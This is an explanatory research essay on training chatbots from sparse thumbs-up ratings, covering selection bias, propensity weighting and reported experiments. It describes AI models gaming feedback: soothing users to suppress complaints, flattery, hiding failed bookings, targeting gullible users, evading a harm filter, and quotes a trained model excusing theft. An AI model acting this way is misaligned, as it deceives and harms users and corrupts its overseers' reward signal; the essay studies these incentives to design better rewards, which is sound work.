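Very dissatisfied buyers left feedback far more often than mildly dissatisfied ones, which fits the common belief that people with extreme opinions speak up. The 41% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 22% to 77%. By these estimates, about 55% of buyers who left no feedback were dissatisfied, compared with 18.5% of all buyers.

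The method relies on eBay buyers and sellers being able to rate each other. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either told the truth or said nothing, and worked backwards from how often both sides, one side or neither left feedback. A chatbot's developer can't copy this, because only one party to the conversation gives a rating.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a simpler measure by Nosko and Tadelis called "effective percent positive." It divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, whereas eBay's own score divides them by all ratings. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One gets 50 positive ratings and one negative, and the other gets 80 positive and two negative. Their eBay scores are almost the same (98.0% and 97.6%), but their effective percent positive scores are 50% and 80%.

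In a chat, silence often means that the user is satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, since users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. A measure that treats silence as failure would count most of these users as unhappy.

Clicks on rating buttons are also rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks, from March to May 2025. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it is weak evidence about casual users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, give a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, but their source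 is an earlier publication of their own method.

Developers can also look for feedback in what users type. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each user message that followed an assistant reply. The model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which together is 13 times as many turns as users rated with the buttons. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. But a third of conversations contained only one user message, so they had no follow-up to label.

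Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Action Dialog Policy Learning from Logged User Feedback*, prefer to learn from retries, interruptions and rejections such as "No, I asked for Chinese food!" because they consider end-of-conversation ratings expensive and sometimes unreliable. They also warn that logs contain no reactions to messages the old policy never sent. A single message can also be hard to score. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who praises an answer and, in the same sentence, asks the model to continue from step 17.

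The people who rate can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude.ai conversations that had user feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the conversations changed or different users began to give feedback.

### What silence is worth

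Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, and each thumbs-up is worth +1 and each thumbs-down −1. Sixty per cent of users are satisfied, and 2% of those click thumbs-up. The other 40% are dissatisfied, and 6% of those click thumbs-down. Now suppose a new policy soothes dissatisfied users, or wears them down, until only 1% of them click thumbs-down, without making anyone more satisfied.

| | Before | After |
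|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 120 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down | 240 | 40 |
| Silent | 9,640 | 9,840 |
| Mean reward if silence scores 0 | −0.012 | +0.008 |
| Positive share if the developer discards silence | 33% | 75% |

The chatbot would have had to satisfy 85% of users to reach a mean reward of +0.008 under the old click rates. If it satisfied nobody under the new rates, it would get −0.010, which is higher than the −0.012 it got under the old rates when it satisfied 60% of users.

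The example separates two influences on the reward. The mean reward is the product of the chance that a user rates and the average rating among those who do:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = P(O=1)\times\mathbb{E}[r\mid O=1].$$

Mood can affect the score that a rater gives, but here the reward rises only because fewer dissatisfied people rate.

Discarding silent conversations still leaves the policy with an incentive to keep users from complaining. Suppose the training baseline is the average rating, which is −0.33 before the change. A thumbs-up then gets a credit of +1.33, a thumbs-down gets −0.67, and a discarded conversation gets nothing, just as if it had been scored at the baseline. The policy's credit is therefore 0.67 higher when a user stays silent instead of complaining. Under the new click rates, satisfaction could fall from 60% to 20% before the positive share of ratings returned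 to 33%.

A reward model fitted only to rated conversations has the same weakness. If soothing messages keep complaints out of the data, the ratings that follow them will be mostly positive, and the model will give those messages high scores.

The developer could instead follow Nosko and Tadelis by giving a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for everything else. In the example, the reward is then 0.012 before and after the change, so the policy gains nothing by preventing complaints. But the reward now rises with anything that makes satisfied users click thumbs-up more often, and it doesn't fall when an indifferent user becomes angry.

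*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with signals such as copying a response. It models the signal as $Y=Y^*T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the response and $T$ is 1 if she is inclined to act on her opinion. A copied response has $Y=1$, so both must be 1. An uncopied response might be bad, or the user might have liked it without copying it. People often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A developer who treats uncopied responses as failures will therefore train the system to favor the kinds of responses people copy.

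For each uncopied response, Wang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that the user liked it anyway. They prove that the correction is unbiased if those probabilities are right, and it worked well on feedback they simulated from existing datasets. But the method uses the text to estimate $Y^*$ and $T$ separately, and assumes they are independent once the text is known. It would therefore miss a user who keeps quiet because she is unhappy in a way the text doesn't show.

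### How an assistant could change who rates

The simplest way for an assistant to raise its ratings is to ask for them at a good moment. Suppose half of the satisfied users thank the assistant, and asking for a rating right after the thanks raises their click rate from 2% to 20%. The number of thumbs-ups rises from 120 to 660. If complaints don't change, the mean reward becomes +0.042 and the positive share becomes 73%. The ratings improve because the assistant has learned to ask users who are likely to approve, although it hasn't deceived anyone or given better help.

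The assistant could also reduce complaints by ending conversations early. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns and neutral ones about four. Hard problems may make conversations both longer and more frustrating, but if frustration builds up over a conversation, an assistant that declares the matter closed on turn four will receive fewer complaints. Where a rating form appears only after a conversation finishes, prolonging the conversation works better. The assistant can keep asking the traveller for one more document until she gives up without seeing the form.

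Discouraging complaints is the least visible method. An assistant might tell the traveller how patient she has been, say that it is doing its best, or suggest that her case is unusual and nobody could have solved it faster. Dellarocas and Wood found a partial parallel on eBay, where mildly dissatisfied traders became less likely to post an unfavourable rating after their trading partner had posted praise. But eBay ratings were public and traders could retaliate, whereas a chatbot's user risks almost nothing by giving a thumbs-down, so praise from a chatbot may have a weaker effect.

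A developer who trains on reactions from a live product can't tell this from an apology that satisfies the traveller, because neither leads to a thumbs-down.

### Weighting the ratings that arrive

**Inverse-propensity weighting** tries to make each rating stand for similar conversations that received none. If a conversation had a 2% chance of a rating, its rating counts 50 times. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the method to recommender systems, where people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. For $N$ conversations, the estimated average rating is

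$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,O_i=1}\frac{r_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$, the **propensity**, is the chance that conversation $i$ gets a rating. A rating that appears with probability $p_i$ and counts $1/p_i$ times contributes the right amount on average, provided $p_i$ is never zero.

With the correct propensities, the method solves the thumbs example:

$$\frac{120/0.02-240/0.06}{10{,}000}=\frac{6{,}000-4{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.2.$$

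This is the right answer, since 60% minus 40% is 20%. After the change, the 40 remaining complaints each count 100 times instead of about 17. The answer is still 0.2, so the policy would gain nothing by discouraging complaints.

The propensities are hard to estimate. Schnabel and colleagues suggest predicting them from recorded features, such as a customer's age or whether a shop promoted the item. This assumes that, once the recorded features are known, neither the rating itself nor any hidden factor affects whether a user rates, which is the missing-at-random condition. If nothing in the record indicates who was dissatisfied, every conversation gets the same propensity of 3.6%, and the weighted average is −0.33, the same as the average of the raw clicks.

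Morandi and Viswanathan used simulated user clicks to measure errors in the estimated share of good responses. They started with 20,000 language-model responses that GPT-4 had scored for quality and kept about half, covering 18 topics. When click rates differed only by topic, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points, and weighting by topic reduced the error to 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users could be up to 30 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the error was 43 points for the raw average and 31 points with weighting.

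More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because there are too many unknowns. For each topic, the developer knows the share of conversations with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down. She needs the share of satisfied users and two click rates. The original 120 thumbs-ups and 240 thumbs-downs fit all of these possibilities:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
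|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 24.0% |

Morandi and Viswanathan avoid this problem by supplying rough click rates in advance, including an assumption that dissatisfied users click about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones. This keeps their errors between 4 and 13 points. The approach seems reasonable for monitoring a system that doesn't learn from the clicks, but it is riskier as a reward because the policy can make the assumption false. In the thumbs example, dissatisfied users at first clicked three times as often. A developer who assumed this was still true would conclude from the 120 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs that 90% of users were now satisfied.

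Outdated propensities fail in the same way. If the developer still uses 6% for dissatisfied users when only 1% of them now rate, the weighted average rises from 0.2 to 0.53. Schnabel and colleagues' formula for the bias contains the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one, which is one-sixth here, so dissatisfied users count for only a sixth of what they should.

Even an up-to-date average propensity is not enough for training. Suppose the policy soothes half of the dissatisfied users, who then click 1% of the time, and leaves the other half at 6%. The average propensity is 3.5%, and weighting each click by $1/0.035$ makes the overall estimate correct. But the average penalty is $0.01/0.035\approx 0.29$ for each soothed user and 1.71 for each of the others. Training will still favour soothing, because it compares conversations with one another. To remove the incentive, the developer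 needs the right propensity for each kind of conversation the policy can produce.

### Asking a random sample

Schnabel and colleagues' other method estimates propensities from a small random sample. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(O=1\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid O=1)\,P(O=1)}{P(r)}.$$

We can get every term on the right side of the equation from the clicks except $P(r)$, the share of all users who would give rating $r$. If 40% of users in a random sample are dissatisfied, the propensity for a thumbs-down is $0.667\times0.036/0.4=0.06$, which is the correct value.

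They tested this on song ratings from Yahoo. The training data contained over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves, and 5,400 users had also rated ten songs picked at random. They used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities, and weighting reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second dataset, 290 crowdworkers rated coats from an online shop, and weighting based on recorded features reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

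For a chatbot, the equivalent is a program that picks conversations at random and asks their users for a rating. The program should also choose when to ask, so that the assistant can't wait until a user says thank you. Random selection makes the users who are asked a representative sample, but some may still not answer.

Suppose the program asks 1,000 of the 10,000 users for a rating, and 60% of those asked are satisfied. If half of the satisfied users answer but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, the program collects 300 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, a positive share of 75%. If soothing cuts the dissatisfied users' response rate to 10%, the positive share rises to 88%, so there is still an incentive to silence people.

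The answers do narrow the possible range for the share of satisfied users. With 600 people not responding, that share must lie between 30%, if all of them are dissatisfied, and 90%, if all are satisfied. The original thumbs data alone allow anything from 1.2% to 97.6%.

Willing participants can respond at a much higher rate. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people used an assistant for genetic analysis and submitted feedback 96 times for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. Coverage may have been higher, since one piece of feedback could cover several conversations. Individual rates ranged from 67% to 100%. But customers with a refund problem are unlikely to be as diligent as participants in a clinical study.

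Random ratings are also scarce. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) calls them costly and small in scale, and describes methods that use a few of them to correct a much larger biased set. These methods work best when the bias is the same throughout the large set. In the example, the program has 400 answers. If the policy uses a particular soothing phrase in 5% of conversations, only about 20 of those answers come from conversations containing it, too few to show whether the phrase satisfies people or just keeps them quiet.

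## Does training actually produce this behaviour?

Training does produce this behaviour in simulations. Simulated recommender systems have learned to change users so that later recommendations succeed, and language models trained on simulated ratings have learned to lie, to agree with anything and to encourage harmful habits. But nearly all the language-model results concern single responses. The evidence that a chatbot learns to influence a user early in a conversation to get a better rating later comes mainly from one simulated environment with two turns. Among deployed products, the best-documented case is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the model's flattery.

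### Why a profitable behaviour may go unlearned

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three properties of incentives. An incentive is **present** if a behaviour would raise the system's score. It is **revealed** if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and **hidden** otherwise. It is **pursued** if the system behaves that way.

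If falsely warning a user that refunds take three weeks raises the final rating, there is an incentive to give that warning. The incentive is hidden if training rewards each message only for the user's immediate reaction, because the benefit comes too late to count. If training credits the whole conversation but stops after a day, the incentive may be revealed without the model learning to pursue it.

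One obstacle is exploration, since training can reinforce only what the model already sends. Suppose the starting model gives the false warning in one conversation out of 100,000. Qian and colleagues' experiments used 1,024 conversations per training step, and at that rate the warning would appear about once every hundred steps. But the model may produce milder versions more often. A model that never mentions three weeks may sometimes write that refunds "can take a while". If that phrase raises ratings, training makes it more common, and the model's next variations build on it.

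Ratings are also noisy. Suppose the warning raises the average rating by 0.1 on a five-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. A developer comparing two openings, who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), needs this many ratings for each:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{2\times 7.85\times 1.2^2}{0.1^2}\approx 2{,}260.$$

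Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference. If users rate 1% of conversations, each opening needs 226,000 conversations to get 2,260 ratings. An effect of 0.5 would need only about 90 ratings, or 9,000 conversations, because the number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. This assumes that the people who rate are a representative sample, which they often aren't.

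Training moves the model a little after every batch, partly toward higher ratings and partly at random, without running a significance test first. The calculation gives a rough idea of how much data is needed before the movement toward higher ratings stands out from the random movement.

Noise that is unbiased, meaning that it averages zero whatever the assistant wrote, slows learning without removing the incentive. If random error $\varepsilon$ of this kind enters the rating $G$, the average update stays the same:

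$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G+\varepsilon-b)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w\big].$$

Error with a standard deviation of 1.2 would double the variance, so the developer would need 4,520 ratings for each opening instead of 2,260. The warning would still raise the average rating by 0.1, and the developer could detect that increase with more data.

A large service has that data. With ten million conversations a day and ratings on 1% of them, it collects 100,000 ratings daily. If half the conversations used each opening, one day's ratings would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.02. Even if only one conversation in a thousand contained the warning, the service would get 100 ratings of it a day. Because the comparison group is so large, it would need only about 1,130 of these ratings to detect a difference of 0.1, which would take under two weeks. The service can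 therefore train on effects too small for any laboratory study to find.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. When the model chooses between two messages, the best policy under the standard penalty multiplies the starting odds of a message by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the message's advantage in reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the flattery example with $\lambda=0.8$, flattery gets 0.2 more reward than work. If the starting model flatters 1% of the time, training with $\beta=0.1$ raises this to about 7%, while $\beta=0.02$ raises it to more than 99%.

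How much protection the strong penalty gives depends on which model the developer measures distance from. If she retrains the model regularly and each time penalises only its distance from the latest version, the multipliers accumulate, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ give the same result as one round at 0.02.

Long conversations also make this behaviour harder to learn, because more of the variation in the final rating comes from later messages and replies. This makes the effect of the opening harder to detect, and training can become unstable before the model learns the behaviour.

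### Incentives that a new training method reveals

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner meant to maximise only its immediate reward would ignore future rewards. In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
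| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating resembles using a message to improve the user's mood so that a later rating is higher. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should defect.

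Agents trained by a simple method did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often came to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same and each agent still valued only the current round. Agents that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the selection step copied them.

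Q-learning, a second method, failed without any such selection. It keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Krueger and colleagues found that it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent mostly repeats itself, its cooperative rounds tend to follow cooperation and earn 0, while its defections tend to follow defection and earn −0.5. The estimates can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, even though defection is better in any single round.

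This matters for a developer who thinks rewarding each response separately makes her safe. Suppose she trains several versions of a chatbot that way and releases the one whose users are happiest after a week. She can end up choosing a version that prepares users to give higher ratings later, even though training never rewarded any message for that. I expect the effect to be much weaker than in the experiment, because a company compares only a few versions, and the agents failed more often when populations were large and selection was frequent.

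The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also caused faster and larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users who stayed. These extra changes appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, recommenders given population-based training changed users less than ordinary ones did. The simulation was built so that every recommender would change its users, so the informative result is that population-based training increased the change.

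As one remedy, the researchers moved agents between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from an agent's investment went to whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) note that the learners in earlier work were far from current recommendation algorithms. They trained a recommender by Q-learning with a reward for long-term engagement, as in recent research on news recommendation.

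They first define a test for whether a system exploits its influence over people. The test compares the policy the system learned with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence. This distinguishes a recommender that changes people by accident from one whose choices depend on being able to change them.

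In their simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each right-wing article she is shown makes her more likely to click left-wing articles later, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views polarised social media users, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

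The recommender learned to polarise every kind of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before returning to the left-wing articles they had become more likely to click.

The strong left user would click on an average of 12 out of thirty left-wing articles. Suppose the recommender instead shows her eight left-wing articles, then seven right-wing ones that raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to its 75% maximum, then fifteen more left-wing ones. The expected total is then $8\times0.4+7\times0.1+15\times0.75\approx15.2$ clicks. Showing the right-wing articles reduces the expected total by 2.1 clicks, but each later left-wing article adds 0.35 more than it would have before, so the strategy gains clicks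 overall if more than six recommendations follow the right-wing articles.

This is the clearest demonstration of shaping over time, because the early recommendations are bad in themselves and worthwhile only for their effect on the user. The setup also made this behaviour easy to produce. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, because a more modern version might have settled on a good policy that did not polarise users. The recommender also received a reward at every step, so it could benefit from a polarised user many times, while a chatbot that receives one final rating can benefit only once.

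### Training a language model on simulated thumbs

The main experiments on language models are those of Williams and colleagues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and repeated the following procedure until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, starting from a large collection of situations written by another language model.
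2. A language model playing the user rates each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 10, and the conversation's score is the average.
3. The best sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes messages like those in the first group more probable and messages like those in the second group less probable. It needs only separate good and bad examples, which is what thumbs provide, and not pairs of responses to the same prompt.

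The four environments differ in what pleases the user and in how many messages the trained model writes.

| Environment | Assistant's messages | What the model learned | Does the design let an early message change a later rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | To encourage addiction, theft or violence when the user wants approval | No |
| Political-questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views | No |
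| Booking-assistance | 2 | To hide a failed booking | No |
| Action-advice | 2 | To play down the risks of a harmful act the user is considering | Yes |

The starting model behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist wants to sell medication from work to pay for her gambling. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

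The result also appeared with other models and another algorithm. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, became much more harmful too. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Some of the behaviour spread to situations outside the training. For example, the model trained on action-advice also lied about bookings.

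The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences into the instructions. In the overspending conversations, they told the rater that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment shows that a few rounds of training can overcome a model's safety training when users reward such answers, but it can't establish that real users do.

Learning was also much easier than it would be with people. Every message got a rating, whereas real users rate perhaps one conversation in a hundred. Each score was the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each, which removes most of the randomness of a single click. That randomness is the main reason the earlier calculation required 2,260 ratings. So the speed at which these models changed is weak evidence of how fast a deployed chatbot would change.

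### Finding the vulnerable two per cent

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rate approval highly, and others, who prefer to be told not to go ahead. The model received notes, as if from earlier conversations, describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

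Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. When two versions of a chef with an anger problem sent the model nearly identical messages, it praised the independent one for facing his behaviour but told the gullible one that his wife should be more submissive.

In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model could use almost any cue to tell them apart, not just the word "gullible". When the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when gameable users were described as gullible. One proposed explanation is that the "gullible" description may at first have made the safety-trained model more careful.

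Two of the follow-ups involve earlier turns. In the first, the users' opening messages differed only subtly, and the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two. In the second, the starting situations were identical, so the model could distinguish users only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The model was using the conversation to identify who would reward it, which an end-of-conversation rating would also encourage. It didn't need to change these users' tastes, which were fixed before the conversation began.

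The last result would probably be weaker if only 2% of users were gameable, as the researchers expect. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected reward only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. Raising that probability from 2% to above 50% takes a cue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Notes from earlier conversations can supply one, but a single reply from the user rarely will. In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Williams and colleagues changed their claim that training "will" learn to target the 2% to "can", and added that the incentive depends partly on how easy such users are to identify.

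### How much of this is shaping across turns?

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the user arrives with her preferences, the model writes one message, and she rates it. In booking-assistance, the trained model adds up to two messages to a conversation whose earlier turns another model wrote in advance. The trained model's main gain comes from misinforming the user in the message she is about to rate.

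Action-advice is the only setting designed so that an early message affects later ratings. In it, users who try something harmful enjoy it. In one conversation, a user asks whether she can safely skip a dose of the medication that protects her transplanted organ. After the assistant replies, a model estimates how likely she now is to skip it, and a program uses that estimate to decide at random whether she does. Training greatly increased the share of users who went ahead with the harmful action, mostly because the assistant left out the drawbacks.

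The argument predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. The score also includes the user's rating of the first message, and the rater's instructions describe her as emotional and as hating responses that refuse to engage. A permissive first reply may therefore have scored higher regardless of what she did next. One could separate the two effects by training a second model on the first rating alone and checking whether it influences people as strongly.

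Longer runs, of up to ten steps, were unstable and showed no significant added harm. The researchers expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective. This is reasonable, but these runs do not confirm it, and their failure is some evidence that influencing a user slowly is harder to learn than writing a flattering or dishonest sentence.

### Safety data and filters

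Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the ratings while preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data, including comparisons made by Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour did not fall much.

Adding safety data improved the model's results on standard tests, which could mislead a developer. On one sycophancy test, where higher scores are worse, the starting model scored 0.14. The model trained with 2% gameable therapy users scored 0.13, so the test did not detect the problem. A model trained on therapy-talk with safety data added scored 0.06, although it still encouraged harmful plans. General tests rarely detect the behaviour because they contain few of the cues that trigger it.

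The second method used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the highly rated ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, particularly in therapy-talk, but no version was best in every case.

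The filter failed for different reasons in different environments. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model kept producing them because it had learned from borderline examples that passed. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter missed much of the harm, even though its booking instructions stated that the user couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

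Filtering also led the booking model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and to start talking users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. The filtered model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that he try a shorter film first. Each sentence of the reply was defensible, but the model never told him that the ticket search had failed. He may never find this out, whereas he would eventually have discovered that a claimed booking didn't exist.

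In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole. When developers detect and remove one form of manipulation, a subtler form appears because the incentive remains. He also said that every technique his team had tried failed, although the paper reports that filtering helped in some environments. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, would probably catch more manipulation, but a developer with a stronger judge is likely to be training a stronger chatbot too.

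### What has happened with real users?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 remains hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The company later described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

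A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply loses 0.2 on the main reward and gains 1 on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the weight, flattery changes the total reward by $0.9\times(-0.2)+0.1\times1=-0.08$, so training discourages it. At 20%, the change is $0.8\times(-0.2)+0.2\times1=+0.04$, so training encourages it.

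Users' approval seems to have also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, the company's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials comparing it with the old version liked it, and that persuaded the company to launch. Selection of this kind can reveal a hidden incentive, although here the thumbs reward had already favoured flattery during training.

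I think the episode is fairly good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, but poor evidence about shaping users across turns, because users rate individual responses and a flattering response can earn a thumbs-up without any preparation in earlier turns.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things involve some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback or engagement. They say the published messages in one case resemble those of their own trained models. The connection is suggestive, but it rests on a few conversations, and companion chatbots also attract lonely users and play emotional roles, which could also contribute to the harm. None of the accounts the researchers cite includes a comparison of the platforms' models before and after this kind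 of training.

The reward that Han and colleagues based on heart reactions at Meta also scores single responses, but it could still encourage a model to steer the conversation. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so a model could earn more reward by bringing conversations to a warm close whether or not the user had finished, which would be feedback gaming.

The most informative test would train a language model directly on users' ratings of whole conversations it has just held. Neither *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* nor *CharacterFlywheel* runs this test. The Cambridge telephone system learned from such ratings, but it could choose only from a short list of actions, none of which allowed flattery.

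OpenAI's response to its own episode may bring deployed training closer to the case that matters here. OpenAI said in its first statement that it was revising how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should reduce the reward for flattery if people tire of it. But it also rewards effects that take weeks to appear, and a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being very satisfied with it.

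## Which changes to the reward would remove the incentive?

In the two-turn example, flattery earns extra reward through one path, $A \to M \to R$. The assistant's choice changes the user's mood, and her mood changes her rating. A developer can remove the second arrow by getting the rating from someone else, or from the same user once her mood has passed. The developer can also keep the ratings but stop training from crediting a message with later ratings, or calculate the reward as if the message had not changed the user's mood. Filters and added safety data do none of this, so influencing the user still earns extra reward after the developer has removed the worst examples.

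### Changing who rates, or when

A stranger evaluating in a neutral mood prefers work to flattery, but a false statement can fool them too. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a separate evaluator's beliefs also depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant still has a reason to shape those beliefs.

The developer could instead ask the same user for a rating later. With $\lambda = 0.8$, flattery stops increasing the reward once a quarter of its effect on her mood has worn off. But fewer users will answer a later request, and a lasting change, such as a habit of relying on the assistant, will still affect the ratings of those who do.

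Delay also lets the user find out what happened. A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, because she hasn't yet received the refund or slept in the hotel room. Liang and colleagues write the value she expects at that point as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation and $b$ is what she then believes about the world. $EU(s,z)$ is the value she would get on average if the world were in state $s$ and she acted as a person in state $z$ would. The assistant can raise this number by making her too optimistic. Their alternative is

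$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big],$$

where $P^W$ is the forecast of a separate model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. Her state of mind still affects what she does next, but it no longer affects the estimate of how that turns out.

Since nobody can wait for real consequences on every training conversation, Liang and colleagues simulate them:

1. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as whether to buy a product.
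2. A language model acting as the world model produces the outcome.
3. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome gives feedback.
4. Training uses that feedback in place of the user's immediate rating.

They argue that this works even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user. That removes the incentive to distort the forecast, but a bad forecast can still reward lying. In the hotel example, a real booking was worth 1 to the user, an admitted failure 0 and a false confirmation −2. Suppose the simulator has no access to the booking tool's output and treats 90% of confirmed rooms as real. Every confirmation then earns 0.7 on average, true or false, so the assistant gets more reward for confirming a room it failed to book than for admitting the failure. If the simulator treats only half as real, every confirmation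 earns −0.5 on average, and the assistant does best by never confirming a booking. A simulator with access to the tool's output gives 1 for a true confirmation and −2 for a false one.

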